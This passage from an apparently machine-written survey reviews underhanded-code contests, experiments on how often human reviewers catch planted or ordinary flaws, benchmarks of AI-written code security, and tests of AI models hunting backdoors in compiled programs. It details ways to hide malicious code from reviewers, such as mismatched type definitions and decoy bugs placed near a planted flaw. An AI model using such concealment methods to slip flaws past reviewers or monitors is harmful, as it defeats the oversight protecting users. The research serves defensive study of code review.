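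Åkesson won this time, with a program whose source Åkesson (2016), in *Faking Fissile Material*, puts at 66 lines. It first checks that the scan contains enough radiation, then smooths it and compares it with the reference by a common statistical method. The flaw works as follows:

1. The code is in two files that both use a type of number called `float_t`. One file defines it as a number that takes up eight bytes of memory. The other uses the standard definition, which on the intended machines takes up four.
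2. The first file passes a list of eight-byte numbers to the comparison function in the second, which reads them as four-byte numbers.
3. Since the function expects a list half as long in memory, it stops halfway through the scan. The values it does read are distorted, so that a count of 10 and a count of 1,000 look fairly similar.
4. The host country leaves a little plutonium in the fake and adds another material that shows up strongly in the half of the scan that the function never reads. The fake then has enough radiation to pass the first check, and the function finds it similar to a real warhead.

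Craver found nothing else in the code that looked even slightly suspicious. Reading the two files separately would not help much, because each makes sense with its own definition of `float_t`. A reviewer would have had to check whether the two definitions match. Åkesson notes that the trick does not work on 32-bit x86 computers running Linux.

### Judges who knew there was a flaw

The contests show that people can write malicious code that looks innocent, but not how often reviewers detect it. Craver did not report how many flaws the judges found before they opened the explanations. He also included no clean programs, so the false alarm rate is unknown, and a judge who called every entry malicious would have been right every time.

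Unlike ordinary reviewers, the judges knew that every program had a flaw and what kind of harm it did, which makes their failures more significant. In the 2014 contest, about surveillance on a social network, Craver studied a very short and readable entry by Domenico Andriole for some time without finding the bug, which was not in the code he was reading. A comment near the top of the file mentioned that another function downloads the user's profile picture when it saves a message. Users who choose a web address they can monitor for their picture will see the download and learn that they are under surveillance. A reviewer with no reason for suspicion would probably have done no better, but this is one entry, which Craver singled out because it had puzzled him.

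Craver's site presents only the winners, the runners-up and a few other entries, so the average entry was probably easier to spot than these. Åkesson won two prizes, which suggests that skill matters a good deal. But the entrants worked for small prizes, and an attacker who stands to gain more could spend far longer disguising malicious code.

It is also unclear whether real reviews are easier or harder than the judges' task. A 60-line program has fewer places to hide a flaw than a large one. But contestants can design the whole program around their trick, while a contributor to an existing project has to fit the flaw into other people's code. Researchers have since measured detection directly by giving reviewers code with planted flaws.

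### How many tricks simple countermeasures expose

David Wheeler, who had entered Horn's contest himself, later studied whether simple rules and tools could expose underhanded code. He wrote *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (2020) for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government. He saw the problem as a practical one, because somebody had tried to slip such code into the Linux kernel in 2003. He collected examples from contests and online puzzles, then analysed 40 programs from Horn's contest in detail.

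Finding the malicious lines was sometimes hard even with the organiser's summary of each trick. Four of the summaries were wrong or misleading, or did not match the published code. According to one, the flaw came from confusing the letter O with zero, but it actually came from a calculation that assigned every vote to one of the first two rows of a table. Another program had scored 4 out of 10 but contained no flaw in its published form, and Wheeler left it out of the 40.

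Five kinds of trick accounted for 25 of the programs:

- Nine misused macros, which are abbreviations that C replaces with longer text before it compiles the program. If the longer text lacks brackets, putting "not" in front of the abbreviation may reverse only its first part, just as a minus sign before *a* + *b* changes only *a*.
- Seven relied on the resemblance between the letter l and the digit 1, or between O and 0.
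- Five read or wrote outside the memory set aside for a piece of data.
- Two hid working code in what looked like a comment, the notes for human readers that a computer ignores.
- Two used a single equals sign, which in C changes a value, instead of the double sign that compares two values. A line that seems to ask whether a vote is for Kerry then turns it into a vote for Kerry.

Wheeler then chose five countermeasures and worked out which programs each would expose. The counts below come from his program-by-program results, and some programs appear in more than one row.

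| Countermeasure | Programs exposed, of 40 |
|---|---|
| Turning on many of the compiler's warnings | 15 |
| Strict limits on macros | 9 |
| Banning names that look like digits | 8 |
| A tool that detects faulty memory access while the program runs | 5 |
| Colouring and reformatting code so that comments stand out | 2 |
| At least one of the five | 30 |

Of the ten remaining programs, one used misleading indentation, which the compiler should have reported but missed because of its own bug. Wheeler thought that six others would look suspicious to a human reader. In one of the other three, a line that should check for a lowercase or capital N checks for the lowercase letter twice, so votes for Nader, which are recorded with a capital N, are counted under "Other".

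The 30 programs include some clumsy ones that a reviewer would have distrusted anyway. Code that looks innocent is a better test of the countermeasures. Wheeler marked 15 of the 40 programs as suspicious on sight. Of the other 25, the five countermeasures exposed 21, including the winners of both categories, which each trigger a compiler warning.

This is an impressive result for measures that take so little effort, but it probably overstates how well they would work against new attacks. Wheeler acknowledges that he picked the countermeasures after studying the programs. He did not run the memory tool on every program and relied partly on his knowledge of how it works. He also did not measure how often the countermeasures would raise false alarms on honest code. The compiler warned about unrelated mistakes in many of the programs. He rightly did not count these warnings as detections, but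 a reviewer would have to read through them.

The 2004 contestants were also not trying to evade these countermeasures. Horn's rules listed compiler versions up to 3.4 for most systems, and Wheeler used version 7.5, which the entrants could not have tested against. By contrast, all the entries that the Underhanded C Contest listed for 2007 compile without warnings and still look innocent when an editor colours the code. Two people independently submitted the same trick to that contest, which was on weak encryption. Their code swaps pairs of numbers by a method that produces zero when it swaps a number with itself.

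Wheeler suggests that organisations keep some countermeasures secret, so an attacker cannot test disguised code against all of them. He also recommends training reviewers on samples, since he found the tricks easier to spot as he reviewed more programs. But his programs were roughly in order from hardest to easiest, which may explain the improvement.

### Other languages and tricks that need no quirk

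Many of the tricks depend on C, which lets programmers redefine words, write outside the intended memory and change a value in the middle of a comparison. Wheeler cites the programmer Joe Walker, who argued that Java prevents many of them. Changing a language can help even after people have started using it. A 2017 contest used Solidity, a language for programs that move money on a blockchain. Many entrants gave their own variables the names of built-in features, so that a familiar word meant something else. Solidity's developers had begun adding warnings about this shortly before the contest, and they used the entries to improve the language and its tools.

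A contest for Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors, opened in 2016 but never published any entries. Malicious code that looks innocent may be hard to write in Rust, or few people may have heard of the contest, so the lack of published entries is weak evidence either way.

A JavaScript contest in 2015 drew 34 valid entries. Several exploited readers' habits more than the language, by placing a comment above the malicious code, with a link to a programming forum that seemed to explain why the code looked odd. The contest's organiser admitted that he finds it easier to skip code with a good comment above it. Many winners of the Underhanded Crypto Contest, which ran from 2014 to 2018, exploited weaknesses in the cryptography. Wheeler did not analyse these entries in detail, and concluded that specialists have to review such code.

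Meacham's redaction program would leak in almost any language. The loop that leaks the data contains no macro, memory error or confusing name, so none of Wheeler's five countermeasures would flag it. Those countermeasures work best when a program's text misleads readers about what the computer will do, but Meacham's code does exactly what it appears to do. A reviewer can understand every line without noticing that the number of zeros reveals the hidden picture.

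## Experiments with human reviewers and planted flaws

Researchers measure how often reviewers catch flaws by giving them code with known flaws and counting how many they find. A few experiments used deliberately hidden flaws, and others used ordinary security mistakes of well-known types. Detection rates ranged from 3% to more than 80% and depended heavily on what the reviewers knew beforehand.

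### Students who rigged a voting machine

In a graduate computer security course at Rice University, twelve students working in pairs planted flaws in a voting program and then searched for flaws that other pairs had planted. The program, Hack-a-Vote, was a simplified electronic voting machine written in about 2,000 lines of Java. Each pair first spent two weeks playing developers whom a criminal organisation had paid to rig an election without getting caught. Each pair then had one week to examine the altered programs of two other pairs and find every flaw that threatened the election's security. The results appeared in 2004.

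Several pairs designed their flaws to go undetected in the tests that election officials might run. One program gave extra votes to a party only on voting terminals numbered three or higher, because the students expected testers to set up two at most. The flaw in another program took effect only after a certain number of people had voted.

One of the subtlest flaws was in the code that counts the votes. The program keeps a separate total for each candidate, so it has to check whether two names belong to the same person. One pair rewrote that check so that two candidates counted as the same if one name began with the other. If a Kim and a Kimball stood for the same office, one would get both candidates' votes and the other would disappear from the results. In a test election without such names, every total would be right.

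Other pairs attacked the number codes voters use to log in. One pair changed the program so that its random codes depended only on the current minute and second. This left 3,600 possible sequences of codes, so a voter who saw two codes issued at about the same time could work out the others and vote again.

Two pairs audited each program. About two thirds of the flaws were found by both pairs, and all but one of the rest were found by one pair. A single pair therefore found a little over 80% of the flaws on average. The flaw that all four auditors missed was an extra startup option on a voting terminal, which disconnected the terminal from the officials' console and so made the terminal unusable.

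The auditors sometimes noticed the malicious code but misjudged what it did. This happened with the flaw that merged two candidates, although a mistake in that flaw may have made it harder to analyse. If an auditor reports only that the program compares names in an odd way, the maker could easily offer an innocent explanation.

The students had advantages that outside auditors usually lack. They knew the original program well, because they had just spent two weeks looking for places to hide flaws in it. The code was short, clean and well commented, and the rules forbade rewriting large parts of it. They also knew that somebody had tampered with every program they received, so they had a reason to keep looking. But they had other work to do, and they had to audit two programs in a week.

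Real voting software is much larger. One commercial machine, made by Diebold, had more than 50,000 lines of code. An employee of a company that reviewed the code said that it would be easy to hide malicious code in it, and estimated a 99.9% chance that the malicious code would go undetected. That figure is one person's opinion, and an exercise with 2,000 lines can't confirm or refute it.

### Experts who knew where to look

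Reviewers of another voting program, Pvote, had even more help. Ka-Ping Yee had written the program in about 460 lines of Python and made it as secure and easy to verify as he could. He and the computer scientist David Wagner then planted a flaw in it and asked experts to find it. According to Wagner's account in Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013), they told the reviewers that at least one bug was in a particular 100-line section. The reviewers also received a detailed written argument that the original program was secure, and they could ask Yee and Wagner questions.

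Yee and Wagner had planted flaws in the program, so they warned the reviewers to treat them as adversaries who might lie. They promised to tell the truth about anything the reviewers could check mechanically or from an independent source, such as how Python works or what the program does when it runs. They made no such promise about other questions, such as why a line was there. This let the reviewers get up to speed quickly without having to trust what the two said about their intentions.

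Yee and Wagner chose a flaw that the usual pre-election test would not detect. In this functional test, officials cast some ballots, typically with at least one vote for each candidate, and check that the machine counts them correctly.

Wagner later published the altered program as a puzzle for readers, so his account reveals neither the flaw nor how many of the reviewers found it. The reviewers had to search less than a quarter of a very short program, and they knew there was something to find. Experts who miss a flaw under these conditions would probably miss it in ordinary work too, but finding it would be little evidence that a reviewer could do the same with thousands of lines to read and no warning.

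Wagner withheld from his readers the part of the security document that contained the original code. With it, anyone could have found the flaw in moments by having a computer list the differences between the two versions. The course at Rice banned such comparisons for the same reason. Unlike the analysts of Juniper's firewall, a client who receives a new program has no clean copy to compare it with.

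People who download AI models also face this question, because a model comes with code that defines how it computes, as well as weights. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, consider a recipient who runs standard benchmarks and inspects the files in the ordinary way. They used a study of human code review to help assess whether people can detect a backdoor in this code. They argue that recipients should audit the code as well as the weights.

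### Ordinary vulnerabilities and reviewers who expect none

Larger experiments have used *vulnerabilities* (flaws that an attacker can exploit) of types that programmers often introduce by accident. The researchers planted these in the code but made no special effort to disguise them.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 volunteers, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of new Java code for managing employees' vacations. The volunteers knew only that the study was about code review. Each volunteer's code contained one of two vulnerabilities, chosen at random.

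For 80 of them, it was an *SQL injection*, in which text that a user types becomes part of a command to a database. The program looked up an employee roughly like this:

```
command = "find the employee whose ID is '" + typed ID + "'"
```

If somebody types `' or '1'='1` instead of an ID, the command selects every employee whose ID is empty or for whom 1 equals 1. The second condition is always true, so the database returns all employees.

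For the other 66, the flaw was in the calculation of what an employee owes for extra days off. The program multiplied the number of days by a price without checking that the number was positive, so an employee who "bought" minus ten days would receive money instead of paying it.

Both flaws arise because the program uses whatever the user enters without checking it, and a similar check would fix either one. But 52 of the 80 reviewers (65%) found the SQL injection, while only 14 of the 66 (21%) found the missing check on the number of days. Braz and colleagues describe the SQL injection as seven times more likely to be found, but that figure compares the odds, which were 52 to 28 for the SQL injection and 14 to 52 for the missing check, a ratio of 6.9. The share of reviewers who found the flaw was about three times as high for the SQL injection.

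Braz and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity. SQL injection appears in textbooks and popular culture, so a reviewer who sees typed text going into a database command may recognise the attack at once. To notice the missing check on the number of days, reviewers had to think of the attack themselves. When reviewers who caught the SQL injection explained why, they most often said that it is common and easy to notice. Someone planting a flaw in this program would therefore do better to leave out the check, which would also look more like an oversight.

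The code also contained an ordinary bug, a mistake in handling an unusual case, which Braz and colleagues had added to see whether people took the task seriously. Among reviewers whose code had the missing check, 56% found the bug and 21% found the vulnerability. Among those whose code had the SQL injection, 49% found the bug and 65% found the vulnerability. So a security flaw isn't always harder to find than a functional one, at least when it follows a well-known pattern. Reviewers who found the bug were not clearly more likely to find the vulnerability, so skill at finding one may be a poor guide to skill at finding the other.

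In a later experiment, reviewers who received no warning detected flaws at much lower rates. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) had 150 volunteers review 160 lines of Java code that registers website users. The code had two vulnerabilities. After a database error, it wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also scrambled stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly. Of the 33 reviewers who received no security instructions, seven noticed the use of MD5 and only one noticed the password in the log.

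The one reviewer who did worked at a bank that warns its staff about this kind of leak. Several others said they had been looking at different things, such as the code's structure and readability. A reviewer who missed the problem with MD5 wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." Nobody will check for such problems if the people who do that assessment assume that the code reviewers already have.

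### The effect of a warning

The other 117 volunteers in the registration experiment learned that the researchers were interested in security problems and received a definition of a vulnerability. Of the 41 who received only this information, 46% found the password in the log and 61% found the weak scrambling method, compared with 3% and 21% of those without instructions.

Braz and colleagues report that reviewers with security instructions were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but this is again a ratio of odds. Counting both flaws together, reviewers without instructions found 8 and missed 58, while those in the three groups with instructions found 127 and missed 107. The share of flaws found was 12% without instructions and 54% with them, about four and a half times as high.

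In the vacation experiment, the warning came after the first review and was more definite. Braz and colleagues told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming the type, and invited those who had missed it to look again. 13 more people then found the SQL injection, and 7 more found the missing check. In the table comparing the two experiments, the first two rows count the same people before and after the warning, and the last two compare separate groups.

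| Flaw | Found without a warning | Found with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Missing check on the number of days | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Password in the error log | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| Weak method for scrambling passwords | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

The vacation experiment had no group that looked again without a warning, so some of the improvement could come from the extra time. But about half the participants missed the ordinary bug on the first look, and none of them found it on the second. This suggests that people found more vulnerabilities because they had begun to look for them, and many gave that explanation. The registration experiment avoids this problem because each group reviewed the code only once.

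A warning helps people who could recognise the flaw but weren't thinking about security, and does less for those who lack the knowledge. Reviewers with instructions who still missed the password in the log mostly said that they had overlooked it, while those who missed the weak scrambling method, MD5, mostly said that they hadn't known enough. People who spent longer on the review found the password in the log more often, but Braz and colleagues found no clear effect of time on the other flaw. This fits the reviewers' explanations, since reading the code for longer wouldn't teach them that MD5 is unsafe.

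Even so, 45 of the 66 people whose code lacked the check on the number of days never found the flaw. They knew by then that the code contained a vulnerability, and they had only 145 lines to search. In eight of the explanations for missing it, the reviewer had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. A maker could exploit this by leaving a harmless mistake near the planted flaw, so that a suspicious reviewer finds the mistake and stops looking.

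In the registration experiment, adding a checklist to the instructions made no statistically significant difference to how many reviewers found each vulnerability. Of the reviewers with instructions, 35 also had a list of 22 security questions, and 41 had a list of seven that all applied to this code. Both lists included questions that pointed to the two vulnerabilities, and the researchers asked reviewers to answer every question. In both groups, 46% found the password in the log, the same share as with instructions alone. The weak scrambling method was found by 57% with the long list, 68% with the short one and 61% without a list.

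So a reviewer can consider a question about a flaw while looking at the flawed code and still miss it. But the groups were too small to show that checklists have no effect. A 95% range calculated from the estimate for the short list runs from cutting the odds of finding the weak scrambling method by more than half to quadrupling them. The reviewers were also already paying attention to security. Braz and colleagues did not test a checklist without the instructions, so they can't say whether the checklist alone would have reminded people to think about security.

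### Experience and the spread between reviewers

In an earlier experiment, published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to do a security review of a small web application. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, including SQL injection. None of the developers found all seven.

If each developer had had an 80% chance of finding each vulnerability, independently of the others, the chance of finding all seven would have been about 21%, and about six of the 30 developers would have done so. The typical detection rate was therefore probably well below 80%, unless one or two of the vulnerabilities were so hard to find that almost everyone missed them.

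The developers with more experience were not necessarily more accurate or effective. Likewise, in both experiments by Braz and her colleagues, years of professional programming and years of working with Java had no significant effect on whether people found the vulnerabilities. In the vacation experiment, people who reviewed code more often did better, as did those who said they think about vulnerabilities when they write code. In the registration experiment, people who said they think about vulnerabilities were also more likely to find the password in the log.

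Expertise may still matter. Before the registration experiment, Braz and colleagues tried the task on two security engineers, with five and two years in security, and asked them to read the code before seeing the checklist. Both engineers pointed out the two vulnerabilities. Two people are far too few to estimate a detection rate, but someone who has spent two years on security may well be better at this task than someone who has spent ten years on other software. Most volunteers in the experiments also had at least three years of professional experience, which leaves few beginners for comparison.

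The reviewers differed considerably. Of the 117 people with security instructions in the registration experiment, the published totals imply that about 43 found both vulnerabilities, 42 found one and 32 found neither. If finding one vulnerability were independent of finding the other, only about 34 would have found both and 24 neither. Some people were therefore better at the task or tried harder, so the results a company gets from a single reviewer depend on who that reviewer is.

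Adding reviewers helps, but it can take many of them. The missing check on the number of days had a detection rate of 21%. At that rate, it would take 13 reviewers to have a 95% chance that at least one finds the flaw if their mistakes were independent, and more if they tended to miss the same flaws. The pairs at Rice did much better, and two pairs together found nearly everything, but each pair had a week and knew the original program.

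### From known vulnerabilities to planted flaws

The students at Rice caught over 80% of the flaws their classmates had tried to hide, while the volunteers in the other experiments, even after a warning, often missed flaws that nobody had tried to hide. The exercises differ in almost every respect, including the time available and how well the reviewers knew the code, so this doesn't mean that planted flaws are easier to find. The comparison does suggest that a reviewer's knowledge and time can matter more than an amateur's attempt to hide a flaw.

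The people who planted the flaws at Rice were beginners too. They had two weeks, had to work within somebody else's program, and could not test their flaws on practice reviewers. A skilled attacker could do better in all these respects and would avoid any pattern described in a textbook, so reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of an expert's planted flaws than of well-known vulnerabilities.

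The experiments may understate how well reviewers perform, because the volunteers had no stake in the code. Braz and colleagues acknowledge that developers may pay more attention when they review changes to their own projects, where a mistake would affect them. They also expect larger changes to be harder to review, so the experiments may overstate how well reviewers perform on those. The volunteers answered an online invitation and finished the task, with a five-dollar donation to charity as the only reward. In the registration experiment, 357 of the 522 people who opened the link did not finish, and they may have been less skilled or just less patient.

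Many of the figures are also imprecise. One success among 33 reviewers is compatible with a true detection rate from below 1% to about 16%. Each experiment also used only a few flaws, so even thousands of reviewers would reveal little about other kinds of flaw. The SQL injection and the missing check produced very different results with the same program and similar people, so findings from any single flaw may not generalise.

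The biggest gap in these experiments is that they can't show how often reviewers would raise an alarm about a sound program. All the programs at Rice contained planted flaws, as did the modified version of Pvote, and every volunteer in the two larger experiments received vulnerable code. The instruction to look for security problems may have made people better at telling flawed code from sound code, or it may only have made them report more problems, whether real or not. The value of a clean verdict depends on both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, so a higher detection rate alone doesn't show that the instruction made clean verdicts more reliable.

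In the experiment with the 30 paid developers, those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. If one developer lists 20 suspicious places and another lists three, the first will probably catch more of the seven vulnerabilities even if both understand the code equally well, but the client will have to investigate many more false reports. Part of the differences between reviewers' results may come from this difference in caution.

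Researchers could measure this by giving some reviewers a clean version of the same program without telling them which version they had, much as Leike proposed for testing AI critics. This takes a lot of skilled people's time, because many of them would spend hours on code with nothing to find. The experiment is much easier to run with AI reviewers, which can read thousands of flawed and sound programs.

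## Tests of AI systems as writers and reviewers of code

AI systems now write working code for most tasks in current tests. But on tasks where a human programmer once made a security mistake, more than half of the working code from the newest models is insecure. As reviewers, the best systems found about half of the backdoors in one test of compiled programs, and models often reported backdoors in clean programs.

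### Scoring the same code twice

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Most coding benchmarks test only whether programs work, but some also run attacks against each program to test its security. A security score means little by itself, because a program that does nothing has no flaws to exploit. Benchmarks that include attacks therefore compare the share of programs that work with the share that both work and withstand the attacks.

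BaxBench consists of 392 tasks, which cover 28 small server applications, each to be written in 14 combinations of programming language and framework. It runs functional tests on each application and then attacks it with exploits for 13 types of weakness. An application counts as secure if no exploit succeeds. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving AI-written code, notes that exploits originally succeeded against around half of each model's working applications.

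*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) quotes newer results from the BaxBench leaderboard for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Instruction to the model | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 86.2% | 56.1% | 35% |
| General reminder to follow good security practice | 84.7% | 66.1% | 22% |
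| Reminder that names the weaknesses to avoid | 80.9% | 68.6% | 15% |

A general reminder about security reduced the number of insecure programs by more than a third, so the model could often avoid a flaw but didn't do so without the reminder. Many human reviewers likewise missed the password in the error log until someone told them to look for security problems. Naming the weaknesses to the model helped a little more, but a client can do that only after working out what might go wrong. The share of programs that worked fell with each reminder.

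The security score also has errors. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) describes a system that automatically writes new tests and exploits for the same 28 applications. Its exploits broke more programs than those human experts wrote for BaxBench, so a program can withstand one set of attacks and fail against another. But a manual audit found that, in both sets, exploits that overload a server are often spurious. The specification didn't define how much data the application had to handle, so it is debatable whether a program that fails under the load has a flaw.

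Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, took tasks from large existing projects. They built their benchmark, SusVibes, from real security repairs:

1. They find a change in which programmers repaired a security flaw and added tests for it.
2. They go back to the version before the repair and delete the feature that contained the flaw.
3. An AI agent receives the remaining code and a request to write the feature. The request describes what the feature should do and doesn't mention the security risk.
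4. The project's older tests determine whether the new feature works, and the tests from the repair determine whether it is secure.

Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the original, flawed code passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the repaired code passed both. The functional tests therefore do not distinguish the flawed code from the repaired code in any of the 186 tasks.

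The open-source tool SWE-agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, wrote working code more often than any other agent tested. Its code worked on 57.0% of the tasks but was also secure on only 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions were insecure.

One of these solutions was for Django, a popular framework for building websites. The agent had to write the function that checks a typed password against the stored one, which involves a deliberately slow calculation. Some accounts have no usable password to compare against, but the secure version does a slow calculation anyway so that every reply takes about equally long. The agent's version replied immediately for these accounts. Someone who measures the reply times can therefore find out which usernames exist, which helps with targeted scams. The function still accepts correct passwords and rejects wrong ones, as did the routine that leaked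 Ana's password through its timing.

Hints helped less here than on BaxBench, perhaps because the agent's instructions already included a general security reminder. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent which type of flaw to watch for in each task, the share of solutions that worked and were secure rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. They also had the agent choose the likely types from a list. It chose about seven per task, although most tasks had only one, and still missed at least a third of the right ones.

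### Results for newer models

Endor Labs, a company that sells tools for securing code, tests newer models on an extended version of SusVibes. Its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* has 200 tasks from 108 open-source Python projects. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, gives these results from September 2026, which leave out a few tasks with unfairly strict security tests:

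| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 42.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 41.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 29.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32.4% |

Fable 5.1 produced 156 solutions that passed the functional tests, and 67 of them also passed the security tests. A company that ran only the functional tests would have accepted the 89 solutions that failed the security tests.

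One of the tasks Fable 5.1 solved securely comes from Vyper, a language for programs that run on a blockchain. Suppose a list has two entries, and a program tries to replace the list with its own first three entries. The program should stop, because there is no third entry. The flawed version stores the new length before it copies the entries, so its check for a third entry passes and it reads memory outside the list. The fix copies the entries before storing the length. According to Haynes, every functional test in the project would still pass if somebody swapped the two lines back.

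Another task concerned a tool that removes dangerous code from text before a website displays it. The flawed version first removed the dangerous code and then converted unusual characters to ordinary ones. An attacker could write a script with wide versions of the angle brackets. The first step treated the script as harmless text, and the second step converted the brackets, which made the script work. Here too, the repair is to swap two steps that each work correctly.

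Haynes argues that the difficulty probably lies in the problem rather than in one company's model, because models from two companies produced nearly the same share of secure code, about 42%. He also describes a jump from roughly 30% within one generation. But Opus 5 had already reached 44%, and the two similar figures could be a coincidence.

There is better evidence that security has improved over a longer period. In March 2026, Endor Labs tested Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor. The model's solutions worked on 84.9% of the tasks, but they both worked and were secure on 11.2%. Fable 5.1's functional score is barely higher, but its security score is more than three times as high. Part of the change may come from the different tool or from revisions to the scoring. Kadam also tested thirteen current models and found that more capable models write more secure code.

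The functional score alone is a poor guide to security. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% for function in Cursor and 62.6% in OpenAI's own tool, Codex, but its security scores were almost the same, at 24.0% and 22.4%.

Memorisation complicates the comparison, because the repairs in these tasks are public and a model may have seen them in training. Endor Labs looks for signs that a model copied or remembered a repair, and counts confirmed cases as failures. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that this lowered Fable 5.1's security score from 41.3% to 37.4% and Opus 5's from 46.4% to 32.4%. Without the correction, Opus 5 would have come first. The correction makes sense because remembering one public repair doesn't help a model avoid a similar flaw in new code. But an AI model judges the suspicious cases and may get some wrong. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports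 no confirmed cases for Astra. It gives Fable 5.1's security score as 36.9% rather than 37.4%, a difference of about one task.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, found a similar gap in seven programming languages. They made three tasks from each of 150 real vulnerabilities, requiring the agent to write the affected functions, whole files, or a larger part of the project. The six models they tested wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. The best model, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and was secure for 25.1% of the tasks.

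A model that avoided a flaw in one of the three tasks often failed to avoid it in the others. The best model succeeded in all three for only 12% of the vulnerabilities. Agents also almost never avoided flaws that depended on a policy missing from the request. For example, a program that shows a customer's records to everyone can still meet a request that doesn't specify who may read them.

Wu and colleagues also had to rewrite the security tests that came with most of the vulnerabilities. Many of these tests checked a program's text rather than its behavior, so a program could sometimes pass by containing the right comment. The new tests attack the running program. To validate them, they pasted the text of each repair into the flawed code as comments and kept a test only if the flawed code still failed it.

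### Accidental flaws in selected tasks

These percentages don't estimate how much AI-written code is insecure in general. SusVibes and its extension consist entirely of features that a human programmer once wrote insecurely. Wu and colleagues also chose mostly the hardest vulnerabilities available, judging difficulty by the size of the repair and of the project. An agent writing a script to sort photographs has far fewer chances to make such a mistake.

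The SusVibes results also don't show that AI systems write less secure code than people. The original programmers would score zero for security on the benchmark, because it includes only tasks where they made security mistakes. A fair comparison would give the same requests to programmers who don't know about the flaws.

The scores could also be too high, because the security tests in SusVibes check mainly for the one flaw that programmers repaired, and a solution can avoid that flaw but contain another.

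The flaws in these benchmarks also appear to be accidental, as far as anyone can tell. An agent whose code replies too quickly for some accounts behaves like a programmer who has never heard of timing attacks. The gap between the two scores measures what a functional score leaves out, but it doesn't measure whether a model would hide a flaw on purpose. Still, the functional tests would also have missed these flaws if someone had planted them.

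Wei's argument implies that AI systems will write working code reliably before they write secure code reliably. The results fit this prediction but are not strong evidence for it, because the benchmarks consist of tasks where working code is often insecure. Companies have begun to train models on security, so the gap between how reliably they write working code and secure code may narrow.

For now, somebody has to check which working solutions are secure, and Haynes estimates the cost of doing this for Fable 5.1. The model's work on the benchmark cost $672. Having an engineer at $100 an hour spend half an hour on each of the 156 working solutions would cost $7,800. Endor Labs sells products for this kind of work. The half hour is an assumption and may be too low, since many reviewers in the experiments by Braz and colleagues missed flaws in about 150 lines of code. The cost of human review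 is a strong reason to have AI systems do it.

### Backdoors in compiled programs

Static analysers, which predate today's AI systems, are programs that read code without running it and compare it with known insecure patterns, so they miss whatever doesn't match. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites a test on code from GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant. The analyser CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of the samples, while people who read the code found it in 74%. Fewer warnings from such tools don't necessarily mean safer code. Kadam also reports that methods for making AI-written code more secure reduce these warnings far more often than they increase the share of code that both works and is secure.

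An AI model can look for flaws that match no fixed pattern. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find backdoors in compiled programs. The software company Quesma developed the benchmark, BinaryAudit, with Michał Kowalczyk, a reverse engineering specialist.

The researchers planted backdoors in open-source programs that run web servers and other network services. They then compiled the programs and gave the models only the machine instructions. Compiling removes most of the names and structure that help a reader understand code. The models could use Ghidra, a tool from the US National Security Agency that turns machine instructions back into rough source code. In most tasks, a model had to decide whether the program had a backdoor and, if so, locate the function that contained it.

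In the results Quesma published in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, finding 49% of the backdoors, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with 44% and Claude Opus 4.5 with 37%. Grabowski and colleagues were surprised that the models could do this at all. But they had not tried hard to hide the backdoors, and they believed that a skilled person could spot them relatively easily.

In one success, Opus 4.5 found a backdoor in a web server within five minutes. The backdoor let anyone run commands on the server by putting them in an undocumented part of a web request. The model first searched the program for suspicious words and found nothing. It then listed the system functions each part of the program used and noticed that one part could run commands. Finally, it traced where those commands came from and confirmed that the server used this code.

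Opus 4.6 failed to recognize a backdoor that Grabowski and colleagues called embarrassingly obvious. They had added seven lines to a program that assigns network addresses, so that it would run any command it received in a certain kind of message. The model found the right function and detected that it ran a command, but treated this as one of the program's normal features without checking where the command came from. Some students in the Rice experiment also noticed malicious code but misjudged what it did.

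Grabowski and colleagues also gave the models clean programs, which most of the experiments with human reviewers had lacked. The models reported nonexistent backdoors or other problems 28% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, claimed that an attacker could run commands through a setting for how long the program keeps certain records. The model described code that wasn't in the program, which only read the setting as a number.

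In a few tasks, the models only had to identify which of three versions of a program contained backdoors, not locate them. Grabowski and colleagues expected these tasks to be easier, but they weren't. The models often examined functions at random or focused on harmless parts of a program, and never reached the backdoor.

Quesma's results table, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, now covers 26 models, and the best score is still 49%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has also reached that score, with false alarms on 17% of clean programs. GPT-5.2-Codex, at its highest reasoning effort, found 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms. The best scores in the table date from February 2026 or earlier, so they may be a poor guide to newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

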